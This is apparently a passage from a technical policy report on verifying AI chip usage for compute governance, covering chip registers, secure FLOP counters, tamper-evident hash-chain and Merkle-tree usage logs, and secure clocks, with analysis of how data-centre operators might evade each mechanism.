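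To find this gap, the verifier needs a chip register, which lists each chip's owner and location. Scher and Thiergart propose that data-centre operators register their chips with a central regulator and update the entry when a chip changes hands. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* says that a list of individual chips would make checking easier but is not strictly necessary, because operators could declare whole clusters. It also proposes following random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction. Some of this tracking would be unnecessary if chips worked only with a current licence from the verifier, but that would go beyond accounting and give the verifier power to stop the chips.

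Auditors could also find missing chips by examining purchases. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) estimates that an illicit developer working under one proposed set of restrictions would spend about $441 million to produce a model on the scale of Llama 3.1-405B, and several billion dollars on a run of 10^26 FLOP. Much of that money would go on hardware. An operator could split its orders to make them less conspicuous, as money launderers split deposits to stay below reporting limits, so auditors could look for split orders too.

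Location checks help keep the register accurate after the operator installs the chips, because when a chip misses a check, the verifier knows which one to look for. But the verifier has to know a chip's identity before it can challenge that chip, so location checks cannot reveal a chip that was never registered. The register therefore has to begin with the manufacturer's record of every chip it made.

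## Secure monotonic counters

A secure monotonic counter stores a number that can never decrease. For compute accounting, that number would be the total FLOP a chip has performed since it left the factory. The difference between two signed readings would give the FLOP performed in between, without relying on the operator's claims.

Chips already hold several numbers that are easy to confuse with a secure monotonic counter. A serial number identifies the chip and never changes. An activity counter measures work, but it can be reset, because engineers designed it for performance tuning, where resetting is convenient. A version counter blocks old firmware. After the manufacturer fixes a security flaw, the chip raises its minimum firmware version and will not start anything earlier, even with a valid signature. The version counter cannot fall, but it counts firmware releases rather than the chip's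 work.

A secure FLOP count needs a trustworthy measurement of the chip's activity and storage that prevents the operator from rolling back the total.

### What current chips count

Nvidia's H100 already counts FLOP, instructions, memory accesses, power use and traffic to other chips, according to a 2024 RAND report that Ansari cites. The most useful of its readings for a whole fleet is a simpler one. Most AI arithmetic runs on tensor cores, circuits that multiply small blocks of numbers, and a hardware counter gives the fraction of clock cycles in which they are active. Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, show how Nvidia combines this fraction with the clock speed to estimate a chip's output. For 16-bit numbers on an H100,

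FLOP per second = *A* × *f* × 132 × 4,096

where *A* is the active fraction and *f* is the clock speed in cycles per second. The chip has 132 processing units, each of which can perform 4,096 operations per cycle on its tensor cores. With *A* = 1 and the tensor cores' top speed of 1.83 billion cycles per second, the result is the familiar peak of 989 teraFLOP/s.

In tests on 500 matrix multiplications of random sizes, the estimate differed from the H100's true 16-bit utilisation by an average of 1.9 percentage points. Most of the error came from padding. The software fills out awkwardly sized matrices with zeros, which the chip also multiplies. Correcting for padding cut the error to 0.06 points.

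The hardware-based estimate can also be more accurate than the developer's own figure. Across 608 training jobs at Nvidia, the estimate and the training software's reports had a correlation of only 0.53. Some of the disagreement came from mistakes in the software. It reported 54% utilisation for one job on 288 GPUs, when the hardware measurement was 26%, because it had overcounted the model's FLOP about threefold. Excluding the 82 jobs affected by this mistake or a second one raised the correlation to 0.78. These mistakes were not deliberate, so a verifier should expect similar errors in honest declarations.

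The tensor-core reading is an average over at most 30 seconds, so the operator's monitoring software has to add up the readings to get a total for compute accounting. That total is only as reliable as the software. The forum post *flop around and find out llm training workload size* similarly converts reported rates of traffic between GPUs into cumulative byte counts.

The reading also leaves out arithmetic done outside the tensor cores. Pedersen and colleagues reasonably ignore this, since matrix multiplication accounts for 99.8% of the FLOP in a typical layer of a language model. But a verifier's counter has to include it as well, because a dishonest operator could move a hidden run to the H100's ordinary arithmetic units. These can perform about 67 teraFLOP/s at 32 bits, only 7% of the tensor cores' peak, but the 100,000 chips in the earlier example could use them to perform 8 × 10^25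 FLOP in a year at 40% utilisation, eight times the EU threshold.

### Why the readings are not evidence

Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) state in the introduction to *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that whoever controls the server can reset, forge or suppress the counters on a current GPU, but they do not test this. The claim is consistent with Ansari's judgement that adapted performance counters are the weakest design against an adversary, since they were made for debugging and can be reached through firmware interfaces. It also fits the fact that Fleet Intelligence's readings pass through software on the operator's own server.

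The H100's confidential computing mode protects a customer's data from the rest of the server, but Monfared and colleagues note that it does not guarantee an accurate account of the resources used.

Newer chips may be no better at protecting the counters. Pedersen and colleagues used the same two readings on the GB200, a Blackwell product, as on the H100. They were testing accuracy, so their results don't show whether Blackwell's protection is stronger.

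Monfared and colleagues try to avoid the counters. A verifier sends the GPU a puzzle, such as a large matrix multiplication, and times the answer. A GPU busy with something else will usually answer late. This could show that a supposedly idle chip was working at that moment, but not whether it was working in the hours between puzzles. Monfared and colleagues do not claim that the method would withstand a determined operator.

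### Whether a 4-bit operation counts as a whole one

The H100's peak speed doubles from 989 teraFLOP/s with 16-bit numbers to 1,978 with 8-bit ones, and the GB200 is in theory about four times as fast with 4-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. A single training run may use several formats. Pedersen and colleagues followed one on 6,144 GB200s that mixed 16-, 8- and 4-bit arithmetic and sometimes switched to 16-bit alone for debugging.

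Suppose a developer performs 10^25 operations in one run, half of them with 16-bit numbers and half with 4-bit ones. If every operation counts equally, the total is 10^25, which is the EU threshold. If operations are weighted by the bit length of their numbers, a 4-bit operation counts as a quarter of a 16-bit one and the total falls to 6.25 × 10^24, well below the threshold.

Each rule has arguments in its favor. Equal counting follows the plain meaning of "floating-point operation", and a developer who gets a similar model from shorter numbers has arguably done the same amount of training. Weighting prevents the count from jumping whenever chips adopt a shorter format. US export controls already use weighting, rating a chip's peak performance by multiplying its speed by the length of the numbers.

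The tensor-core reading suits weighting operations by bit length better than counting them all equally. It measures active cycles regardless of format, so an hour of full activity gives the same reading at 8 bits as at 16, although the chip performs twice as many operations at 8 bits. Multiplying the number of operations by their bit length also gives the same result for both formats. If all operations counted equally, the verifier would need to know how much of the activity was in each format. The H100 has separate counters for this, which Nvidia's profiling tools can read, but profiling slows the work and engineers normally use it on one job at a time.

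A new counter could avoid the choice by keeping a separate total for each format. This would require storing only a few more numbers, and regulators could later change the weight given to each format without changing the chip.

### Keeping the total when the power goes off

A chip's working memory loses its contents when the power is cut. Flash memory keeps its contents, but an operator could copy them in January, train a model until June and then restore the January copy. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, points out that signing the stored record would not prevent this, because the old record also has a valid signature.

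The remedy is to tie each record to a small counter in protected storage. A chip could do this as follows:

1. It signs a record with its current total and a save number, say 5,001, and writes the record to ordinary flash.
2. It raises the protected counter from 5,000 to 5,001.
3. When it restarts, it checks the record's signature and compares the save number with the counter.
4. If the save number is lower than the counter, the record is old, and the chip reports a rollback instead of resuming from it.

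The operator can still erase or damage the flash, but cannot pass off an old total as the latest. Only the protected counter has to resist tampering, and it only counts up, one at a time.

Fuses are the simplest protected storage. An electronic fuse starts as a 0, and the chip can change it to a 1 but never back. In his firmware design, Petrie suggests using leftover fuses of the kind that hold the version counter, but guesses that a chip has only tens or hundreds to spare. At one fuse per save, 100 fuses would last five years only if the chip saved no more than about once every 18 days.

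### How often to save

A 64-bit counter that counts every FLOP would overflow in about 5.2 hours at 989 teraFLOP/s and start again from zero. The chip can instead count in units of 10^12 FLOP, so that five years of work at full speed would fit in 38 bits. It could also use a longer counter. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) allows 12 bytes, enough to count every FLOP for about 2.5 million years at this speed.

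The harder choice is how often to save. Saving every minute for five years takes about 2.6 million writes. Saving every ten minutes takes about 263,000, but a power cut just before a save can then erase up to 5.9 × 10^17 FLOP from the count.

That is a tiny amount for one accident, but an operator could cut the power deliberately. If it did so to 10,000 chips just before every save, their totals would never increase. At 40% utilisation, the chips could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in about a month, ignoring the time lost to restarting. Each chip would restart more than 4,000 times in that period, so a second protected counter that recorded restarts would reveal the evasion.

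The verifier could then add the largest possible loss for every restart. For an honest chip that restarts once a week, this adds about 3 × 10^19 FLOP a year, or 0.25% of its work at 40% utilisation. The example fleet could leave only 0.8% unexplained, so the correction would use up almost a third of that margin. Saving every minute would reduce the correction to 0.025%.

The chip could also make the correction itself. At each save, it would store its total plus the most computation it could perform before the next save, and after a power cut it would resume counting from that sum. Cutting the power would then overstate the operator's use of the chip, which removes the incentive to do it.

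Older secure counters suggest that this many writes is achievable, but not with every kind of storage. Intel once offered monotonic counters with SGX, a protected mode on some of its processors. When Matetic and colleagues tested them for *ROTE* (2017), each increment took 80 to 250 milliseconds and the storage wore out after about a million writes. A chip that saves once a minute could easily tolerate the delay, but its storage would wear out in less than two years. If it saved every ten minutes, the storage would last about 19 years.

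The trusted platform module (TPM), a security chip found in many computers, has a more durable counter. Version 1.2 of its specification requires the counter to survive one increment every five seconds for seven years, or about 44 million increments. Replay-protected flash, common in phones, checks each write against a 32-bit counter that allows about 4.3 billion writes, although the memory cells may wear out sooner. An accelerator with either kind of storage on its board could save every minute for five years if the operator could not replace the storage. To prevent replacement, the storage and the accelerator would have to share a key or identify each other in some other way.

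### Three ways to build the meter

The cheapest design adapts the activity counters. The chip's firmware would read them, add up the totals, sign the result and send it to the server. Ansari considers this good enough for domestic regulation in the near term, where cloud companies are likely to cooperate, but the counters were not designed to resist tampering by the chip's owner.

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each controls some simple but essential function, such as adding numbers or directing data, and needs regular permission to keep working:

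1. The block generates a random number and sends it to an authoriser, for example a regulator.
2. The authoriser signs a licence for that random number and returns it.
3. The block checks the signature and adds the licensed amount to its allowance.
4. Every operation the block performs reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops and the chip can no longer calculate correctly.

A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, mostly for checking signatures. Even 10,000 blocks would use fewer than 400 million transistors, less than 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. To use the chip without permission, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the functions they control. Ansari considers the redundancy a strength but notes that the blocks are exposed across the chip's surface, with no single barrier around them.

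Petrie designed the blocks as an off-switch, and they make an unusual meter. The allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers on, so the chip keeps no lasting total. The authoriser can instead add up the licences it has issued, which gives an upper limit on the chip's usage. The chip then needs no protected storage, because an old licence does not match a new random number. But the limit may be well above the true figure, because any allowance left at power-off is lost. A block that directs data also counts packets, which the verifier would have to convert to FLOP. The main drawback is that the operator could not use its chips without the authoriser's continuing consent, which is a much greater concession than reporting a number.

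One of Petrie's variants includes a lasting record. Each block numbers its licences instead of using random numbers, and records every licence it uses in antifuses, which, like fuses, can be written only once. Daily licences for five years would take about 2,000 antifuses. Writing to an antifuse requires a high voltage from outside the block, and Petrie warns that an attacker might disable the voltage supply.

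Commercial metering already exists. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) mentions companies that sell operating licences and can use them to switch off chip features remotely. Intel On Demand, a related scheme, lets customers pay to activate features on certain Xeon server processors they have already bought. The processor can produce a meter certificate, which, according to the Linux kernel's documentation, contains figures on the use of the activated features. Intel can therefore report metered use from inside a chip, but the scheme measures paid features on a general-purpose processor and does not total AI arithmetic.

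The third design puts the meter in a separate guarantee processor beside the accelerator or on the same chip, protected by an enclosure. Petrie and Aarne want this processor to be small and open to inspection, so that both sides of a treaty can check it for hidden functions. It could estimate FLOP from the accelerator's activity counters, from the code sent to the accelerator or from its power use. Disagreement between the estimates would suggest tampering.

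A secure guarantee processor can still produce a false total from a false reading. A processor that relied only on the activity counters would share their weakness, so more convincing designs would measure the accelerator independently or sit in the path of its data. Ansari considers how this would affect speed an open question.

Petrie and Aarne's outline for counting FLOP also resets the count to zero after each power cycle and gives each session a new identifier. That suits their aim of adding up the FLOP behind one model without counting any twice. For a lifetime total, the guarantee processor would need protected storage. The identifier would also need a sequence number, or an operator could leave out a whole session without the verifier noticing.

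### What firmware could supply

Nvidia GPUs reportedly contain 10 to 40 small general-purpose processors. According to Petrie and Aarne, one of these processors has full access to everything on the GPU, including the memory controllers. New firmware for that processor could read the activity counters, keep totals and sign them with the attestation key the H100 already has. Customers could install the firmware on chips they already own. They would also have to raise the version counter so that an operator couldn't go back to older firmware that has no meter. The attestation report should confirm that the counter has been raised.

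Some parts of the task depend on hardware that Nvidia has not described in public.

| Part of the counter | Could firmware supply it? | What may need new hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Reading activity | Yes, from existing counters | Locks that stop the server from changing the counters |
| Adding up and signing totals | Yes | Nothing further |
| Separate totals for each number format | Only if the detailed counters can run continuously | Permanent counters for each format |
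| An occasional protected save | Yes, if enough fuses are free | More fuses |
| A protected save every minute or ten minutes | No, unless the board already has suitable storage | Durable storage tied to the chip |
| Resistance to physical attack | Only in part, by comparing several readings | Circuits or an enclosure that detect tampering |

The fifth row is the clearest case for planning ahead, because firmware cannot create write-once fuses or durable protected memory, and spare fuses would run out after a few hundred saves at most. The verifier could partly compensate by collecting and storing signed readings every few minutes. The chip would then need protected storage only to count its restarts. A chip that restarted weekly would use 260 fuses in five years, which is at the upper end of what Petrie thinks might be unused.

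The first row is harder to judge. If the H100's hardware lets firmware block the server's access to the counters, an update could remove the most obvious weakness in the readings. Otherwise, the firmware would be signing numbers that the operator can still change. An attacker with physical access to the chip might also bypass the firmware check by disturbing the voltage at the right moment during startup. Petrie and Aarne describe this as a known attack on devices without special protection.

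## Tamper-evident usage logs

A secure counter records the total work a chip has done. If two signed readings show that a chip performed 10^21 FLOP in December, the verifier still cannot tell from them whether it spent the month on one training run or on answering questions for fifty customers. A usage log divides the total into entries for short periods, so the verifier can compare each period with the jobs the operator has declared.

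Fleet Intelligence's telemetry is an ordinary log rather than a tamper-evident one. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) calls such records "self-certifying" because the organisation that produces them could also modify them.

In a tamper-evident log, the chip writes the entries and signs a short summary of them, so the operator can store the log anywhere. The operator can still change or delete entries, but a changed log will no longer match the summary. *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, by Schneier and Kelsey, pointed out in the late 1990s that cryptography cannot prevent deletion. Preventing it takes write-once hardware, such as a recordable CD or a paper printout. Cryptography can only ensure that someone notices the deletion, and only when the logging machine is next in contact with a machine the verifier trusts.

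### A hash chain with three entries

The summary is a hash, like the ones a chip takes of its firmware at startup. Suppose a chip works from 9:00 to 11:00 at the speed assumed earlier, about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP an hour, and then sits idle until noon.

1. The chip starts from a fixed value, *h*₀, which can simply be a row of zeros.
2. At 10:00 it writes entry 1 (1.4 × 10^18 FLOP) and calculates *h*₁, the hash of *h*₀ and entry 1 together.
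3. At 11:00 it writes entry 2 (another 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP) and calculates *h*₂ from *h*₁ and entry 2.
4. At 12:00 it writes entry 3 (no work), calculates *h*₃ from *h*₂ and entry 3, and signs *h*₃ with its secret key.

The latest value, here *h*₃, is the head of the chain and depends on all three entries. If the operator changes entry 2 to zero, the verifier repeats the calculation and gets a different *h*₂ and therefore a different *h*₃, which does not match the signature. The operator can build a new chain from the false entry but cannot sign its head. Removing entry 2 or swapping it with entry 3 fails for the same reason.

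If a single key signs every log entry, someone who extracts it in June can sign a false history going back to January. Schneier and Kelsey prevent this by changing the key with every entry. The logging machine shares a secret starting key with a trusted machine. After each entry, it replaces the current key with that key's hash and deletes the old one. Nobody can reverse the hash, so an attacker who takes over after entry 1,000 cannot recover the earlier keys or forge the entries they protect.

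This does not protect entries written after the takeover. An operator who breaks into a chip on the day it arrives can fill the log with false entries. The trusted machine also holds the starting key and could forge entries, so under a treaty an accused operator might claim that the verifier had invented the evidence. The chip could prevent this by creating a new pair of signing keys for each period and giving the verifier only the public ones. A simpler protection is to send the verifier each new head promptly. If the verifier received a head in January, it can detect any later change to the entries that head covers, even if someone has since stolen the key.

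### Proving one entry with a Merkle tree

To check one entry against the head of a hash chain, the verifier needs every later entry, or at least the hash of each. In a five-year log with hourly entries, checking an entry near the start requires more than 40,000 hashes.

A Merkle tree shortens the proof by combining the hashes in pairs. For four entries with hashes *e*₁ to *e*₄, the chip signs the root

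*r* = *H*( *H*(*e*₁, *e*₂), *H*(*e*₃, *e*₄) )

where *H* is the hash function. To prove entry 2, the operator hands over that entry, *e*₁ and the combined hash of the last pair. The verifier calculates *e*₂ from the entry, combines it with *e*₁, combines the result with the other pair's hash and compares the answer with the signed root. It never sees entries 1, 3 and 4.

Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to the proof, so a proof for five years of hourly entries needs 16 hashes, or 512 bytes. Crosby and Wallach tested a version of this tree on a log of 80 million events in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009). Proving that any one event was in the log took about 3 KB of data, whereas a hash chain might have required 800 MB.

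The operator can also use the hash tree to prove that today's log extends last month's, by supplying a few hashes from which the verifier can rebuild both the old root and the new one. Without this proof, an operator who had managed to roll a chip back to an earlier state could keep two signed histories, one for export officials and another for treaty inspectors, and each would look valid on its own.

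A further feature, Merkle aggregation, attaches a summary to every pair of entries and every larger group. Crosby and Wallach give the example of a bank that records the largest transaction in each group. In compute accounting, the summary could be the FLOP total, which would let an operator prove how much computation a chip did in May without revealing the figure for any single hour. The chip would have to add up the totals itself, because the verifier doesn't see the individual entries.

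Tamper-evident logs work only if someone checks them. Crosby and Wallach stress that an operator who knows nobody will audit a particular root can tamper freely with the events that root covers. The Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) similarly argues that signed device reports have no effect on security if the verifier stores them where nobody reads them.

Inspectors could analyse logs from only a sample of chips, as in schemes Ansari describes. In the example fleet of 100,000 chips, an operator hiding a 10^25 FLOP run over a year at 40% utilisation would have to falsify the logs of at least 800 chips. A random sample of 500 would have a 98% chance of including at least one of them. At 100% utilisation, the hidden run would need only 320 chips, and inspectors would have to sample about 1,200 for the same chance of detection.

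### When the operator withholds entries

Neither structure proves that a log is complete. Suppose the chip in the first example also signed *h*₂ at 11:00. The operator can hand over only the first two entries with the signed *h*₂ and claim that the chip was off from then on, and every hash and signature will match. The operator can also hand over nothing and claim that the chip was never unpacked. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019) gives the general motive, which is that whoever keeps a log may gain by omitting an entry, or by adding one and later removing it.

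The verifier can send the chip a fresh random number and ask it to sign that number along with its current head. But after a power cut, the operator may have rolled the stored head back to an older one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists four remedies for this problem in certificates, which are signed records of individual jobs, and the same remedies would work for hourly entries.

One way to detect missing log entries is to store a count of the certificates securely on the chip. If the signed count is 4,380 and the operator produces 4,000 entries, 380 are missing. The count should include any entry still in progress. Otherwise an operator could cut the power in the last minute of every hour and leave no record of the previous 59 minutes. An hourly count would reach 43,800 in five years, which is too many for spare fuses but well within the capacity of the older secure counters.

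The chip could also keep its certificates in ordinary working memory and never lose power. At startup, the verifier sends an encrypted password, which the chip holds only in that memory. If the chip can still return the password months later, it has not restarted. This method needs no new storage, which makes it attractive for existing chips, but every restart breaks the proof for the period since the verifier last collected entries. If a chip restarts weekly, the verifier would have to collect entries about every 80 minutes to keep the share of time in doubt below 0.8%, the example fleet's margin at 40% utilisation.

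The third remedy is compute accounting itself. Each certificate records how much computation it covers, so a missing certificate leaves a gap in the total. The operator could claim that the chips were idle during the gap, so the verifier still needs an operation counter or a sensor outside the chip to check.

An outside sensor also depends on trustworthy records. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* trains its detector on recordings of permitted work. If the operator secretly trains a model while making those recordings, the detector can later miss hidden training.

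The last remedy, offline licensing, makes the chip's continued operation depend on the delivery of its log. It could work like this:

1. The chip sends the verifier its newest entries, the signed head and a random number.
2. The verifier checks that the entries continue the log it already holds, then signs a receipt that includes the random number.
3. The chip checks the receipt and carries on for another period.
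4. If no receipt arrives in time, the chip slows down or stops.

An operator that withholds entries now loses the use of the chip. The chip doesn't need a count that survives power cuts, because it can restart without a valid licence each time and the verifier already has its last log head. But an operator willing to lose the use of its chips could still do one licence period's work without reporting it. The example fleet performs 10^25 FLOP in just under three days, so its licences would have to be shorter than that to keep unreported work below that amount.

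As with the off-switch described earlier, the verifier could shut down a data centre for reasons unrelated to compliance. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests a compromise in which a few of the operator's own chips approve the licences and the verifier watches all communication with them. The operator would not need the verifier's permission to license a chip, but the verifier would see each time it did so. Sabotaging the approving chips could halt the whole fleet, so the operator would want to keep spares in a secure place.

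These remedies also assume that the chip always runs the logging firmware. Owners can often turn off secure boot and run other firmware, which would record nothing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes an update that removes the option to disable secure boot, or a secure counter that records every clock cycle the chip runs without approved firmware.

### What an entry would contain

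For compute accounting, each entry would need at least five fields. All of them disclose something about the operator's business.

| Field | Why the verifier needs it | What it discloses | How the operator could hide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter reading | The difference from the previous entry gives the hour's FLOP | How busy the chip is, and so how much demand the operator has | Show only totals for a month or a cluster |
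| Start and end times | They place the work in an accounting period | When large runs begin and end, a possible hint of a product launch | Write an entry every hour, busy or not, and open individual hours only on request |
| Firmware identity | It shows that approved logging firmware was running | Which security fixes the chip lacks | Prove only that the version is on an approved list |
| Neighbouring chips | They connect the records of chips that worked together | The size and layout of clusters | Record a hash of the list |
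| Workload fingerprint | It commits the operator to one description of the job | Which chips or months ran the same job | Mix a fresh random number into each hash |

An operator could build a cluster in which only some chips keep logs. The others could then exchange data or pass on instructions that no log records. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes that each chip check that the others in its cluster run the required software, or that the main processor list their identities.

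Neighbouring chips can also keep evidence of each other's logs. In Schneier and Kelsey's cross-linking scheme, two machines exchange the heads of their hash chains, and each records the other's in its own log. An operator who deletes one chip's December log must then explain the references to it in the neighbouring chips' logs.

The fingerprint is a hash of the job's files, such as its code, data and starting model. The prototype in *AIBoMGen* (2026) produces signed hashes of this kind for training jobs, and an auditor can later check the files against them. It signs everything with a single key managed by the platform. In compute accounting, the operator may run the platform, so the chip would have to sign with its own key instead. A fingerprint stops the operator from changing its description of a job later, but workload attestation is needed to check whether the description was true in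 the first place.

Hashing alone does not hide much, because a verifier could recognise a publicly available model by hashing the public file, or find a counter reading by hashing every plausible number until one matched. The random number in the table prevents this, as long as the operator keeps it secret until opening the entry.

Schneier and Kelsey instead encrypt each entry under a separate key and calculate the chain from the encrypted entries. The verifier can then check the whole chain without reading any entries, and a key to one entry does not decrypt the others. In their design, the trusted machine hands out the keys. An AI company would presumably want to hold the keys itself. It could do so without being able to forge entries if the chip signed the chain with a different key.

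Regulators might also see the logs only after a delay, when the secrets in them have lost value, or the logs might stay on site until an incident, like an aircraft's flight recorder. Petrie and Aarne suggest both. In any of these schemes, the operator might refuse to open an entry when asked. The rules could make refusal itself a violation, an option *Verifying International Agreements on AI* raises for uncooperative parties in general.

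### Storage on the chip and elsewhere

These fields fit comfortably in 256 bytes. With 12 bytes for each of four counter totals, 16 for the times, 32 for each of the three hashes and 8 for an entry number, the contents come to 168 bytes. A 64-byte signature brings the entry to 232. One entry an hour for five years then takes

256 × 24 × 365 × 5 ≈ 11.2 million bytes

or about 11 MB per chip. The whole example fleet would produce 1.1 TB, which fits on a single ordinary disk. One entry a minute would raise this to 67 TB, still a small amount for a data centre. Processing is no obstacle either. The fleet would generate about 28 entries a second, and Crosby and Wallach's prototype handled 1,750 on one processor core.

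A full record of the work would be much larger. Petrie and Aarne estimate that describing every program sent to a chip takes about 10 KB a second. That is 1.6 TB per chip over five years and nearly 160,000 TB for the fleet. The operator could keep the full record for a few months and delete it after an audit, while the permanent log kept each hour's 32-byte fingerprint.

The chip has to keep only the 32-byte head and an 8-byte count. A Merkle tree with totals needs up to 16 hashes and their sums, about 700 bytes, to add the next entry. Even this data can sit on the operator's disk between power cycles if the chip can recognise an outdated copy, which requires the protected counter described earlier. The chip therefore mainly needs a small amount of protected state and a signing key that the operator cannot extract, while log storage is cheap and can be added later.

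### A site with no network connection

Some data centres, particularly military ones, may have no outside connection. A log can still work there because the chip writes and signs its entries on its own. Schneier and Kelsey describe a version in which couriers carry the setup messages on diskettes, and the parties can read a hash over the telephone as an extra check. An inspector could bring a fresh random number into the building and have every chip sign it together with its head and count. For 100,000 chips, the replies would total about 10 MB, and the log entries could stay inside the building. The inspector could check the signatures against a local list of the chips' public keys. Petrie and Aarne note that Nvidia already supports this method for attestation at isolated sites.

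Isolation makes some of the remedies harder to use. If the verifier relies on continuous power, someone has to bring a new password after every restart. Licences of less than three days would need a courier at least every three days, unless the operator's own chips approved them on site under the verifier's watch. Isolation also delays detection. If inspectors come twice a year, an operator with 10,000 chips could finish a run of 10^25 FLOP in the first month and have the model for five months before the inspectors found the missing entries.

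An isolated site depends more heavily on protected state than a connected one. At a connected site, the verifier can collect signed heads every few minutes, which leaves little time for entries to be lost even if the chip protects its state poorly. Between inspections of an isolated site, only the chip can keep a trustworthy count of its entries. The isolated site does not need more log capacity, since six months of entries take only about 1.1 MB per chip.

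## Secure clocks

Each entry in a usage log has a start and end time, and an operator who controls the clock can choose both. A secure clock, which the operator cannot adjust unnoticed, would prevent this. As long as the chip can answer regular checks, though, the verifier's own clock can largely replace a secure one.

### Four kinds of time

"Time" covers four different things here, and a chip can supply some of them without having a clock.

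| Kind of time | Question it answers | Use in compute accounting | Source other than a clock on the chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | Did the job run in December or January? | Assigning work to a reporting period | The verifier's clock at each check |
| Elapsed time | How long was the gap between two readings? | Limiting how much work the chip could have done, and counting chip-hours | The verifier's clock between two checks |
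| Order | Which entry came first? | Detecting removed or rearranged entries | The hash chain in the log |
| Freshness | Is this reply new or a recording? | Making sure a signed reading is current | The verifier's random number |

Even without records, elapsed time limits how much work a chip could have done. An H100 with a peak speed of 989 teraFLOP/s can perform at most 8.5 × 10^19 FLOP in a day, a trivial amount. But at that speed the example fleet of 100,000 chips could reach 10^25 FLOP in about 28 hours, so the limit helps only with short gaps in the records or small numbers of chips.

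The same limit can expose a slow clock. If a chip's counter rises by 2 × 10^20 FLOP in one day by the chip's clock, the counter, the clock, or both are wrong. This test is loose, because an operator running a chip at 40% of its peak could slow the clock to 40% of its true rate before the count looked impossible.

When a chip has not reported for a month, an operation counter shows whether it was switched off or working during that time, but calculating chip-hours also requires knowing how long it had power.

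### Why a location check needs no clock

In the location check described earlier, the landmark server starts and stops the timer. IAPS lists precise timekeeping as a possible addition to a chip, but says the landmark's clock should be enough.

The chip would need an accurate clock only if it timestamped a message when sending it and the landmark measured the one-way travel time. Each millisecond of clock error would then change the calculated distance by 200 km. A clock off by 100 parts per million gains or loses a millisecond every ten seconds, so this design would be much less reliable than timing the round trip.

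A location-only mandate therefore gives manufacturers no reason to add a secure clock. IAPS notes a possible exception for region locking, in which a chip disables itself if it has not recently proved its location. The chip would have to measure the time since its last successful check. The June 2026 amendment does not direct the Secretary to require any such mechanism.

### Drift and lost power

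Digital clocks count the ticks of an oscillator, often a quartz crystal. An error of 100 parts per million (0.01%), fairly large for quartz, adds up to about 8.6 seconds a day or 53 minutes a year. Even at 100% utilisation, 0.32% of the example fleet's work could go unexplained without being enough to hide a 10^25 FLOP run, so drift would use up only about a thirtieth of the margin.

Losing power is far more serious than drift because the clock stops. If the operator switches a chip off for 30 days, its clock restarts 30 days behind, which is about 800 times the yearly drift. Some clocks reset to zero instead, which makes entries from different sessions appear to overlap. Honest operators lose power too, so the verifier cannot treat every interruption as cheating.

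To protect a clock, a manufacturer can put the oscillator inside the chip's package or a tamper-evident enclosure, so that the operator cannot easily replace it with a slower one. It can also add a battery to keep a timer running while the chip is off. But batteries run out, and the clock might be the only reason to fit one, since Petrie and Aarne expect that a tamper-evident enclosure would probably not need a battery. A restart counter is cheaper and shows that the clock may have stopped, though it does not measure how long the chip was off.

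### Trusted time in TPMs and SGX

The trusted platform module (TPM), the security chip mentioned earlier, keeps two times. Under the Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019), a standard for these chips, "Time" counts the milliseconds since the timer received power and returns to zero when it loses power. "Clock" resumes from a saved value after a power cut, and only installing a new owner can set it back. The TPM also counts its restarts.

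The standard allows up to 70 minutes between saves. After a sudden power cut, Clock resumes from the last save and may repeat times it has already reported. An operator who cut the power every 69 minutes could keep the saved value from advancing for months. The TPM turns off a flag called "Safe" after such a cut and turns it back on at the next save, so the verifier could reject any reading taken while the flag is off. The restart counter would also show about 20 power cuts a day.

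The TPM's rules give its owner considerable control over Clock, which is a problem when the owner is also the operator under inspection. The owner can move Clock forward as far as it likes. It can also change Clock's speed by up to 15%, on top of a permitted hardware error of 15%, so Clock could run about 32% fast and gain 118 days in a year. Installing a new owner resets both Clock and the main restart count to zero, although a verifier with an earlier signed reading would notice the drop. A TPM's clock is therefore better at showing the order of two events than at measuring the time between them.

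Intel's SGX, a protected processor mode, relied on a clock outside the main processor. *Trusted Time and Monotonic Counters with Intel Software Guard Extensions Platform Services* (Cen and Zhang, 2017) describes a battery-backed clock in a separate security engine. It reported seconds from a reference point, not the date. Each reading came with a random value, called an epoch, that changed if someone replaced the battery. If two readings had different epochs, the interval between them could not be trusted.

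Messages between the security engine and the processor passed through ordinary software. They were protected against alteration, but an operator could presumably delay one so that an old reading looked current. A clock elsewhere on an accelerator's board would have the same weakness unless the accelerator timed the reply itself.

Intel removed the service from Linux in 2020. It said it had stopped distributing a program the service needed because of "multiple factors", which it did not name.

 

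Intel's server platforms also ship without the security engine, according to Jesus G. of Intel customer support, so the service was missing from the machines most like those in an AI data centre. Intel's *Unable to find Alternatives to Monotonic Counter Application Programming Interfaces (APIs)* reports that some cloud companies use a remote or central source of trusted time instead. A mandate that relied on a clock in the chip would have to require the manufacturer to keep supporting that clock.

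### Reading the counter at each check

A remote clock can also serve compute accounting if each location check returns a signed reading from a secure monotonic counter. With daily checks, it could work like this:

1. At noon on Monday, the landmark server sends a random number. The chip signs it together with its lifetime total, say 4.000 × 10^21 FLOP.
2. The server records the total and the time on its own clock.
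3. At noon on Tuesday, the server repeats the check and receives a total of 4.035 × 10^21 FLOP.
4. The verifier subtracts the first total from the second. The chip performed 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP in 24 hours, or 41% of its possible maximum.

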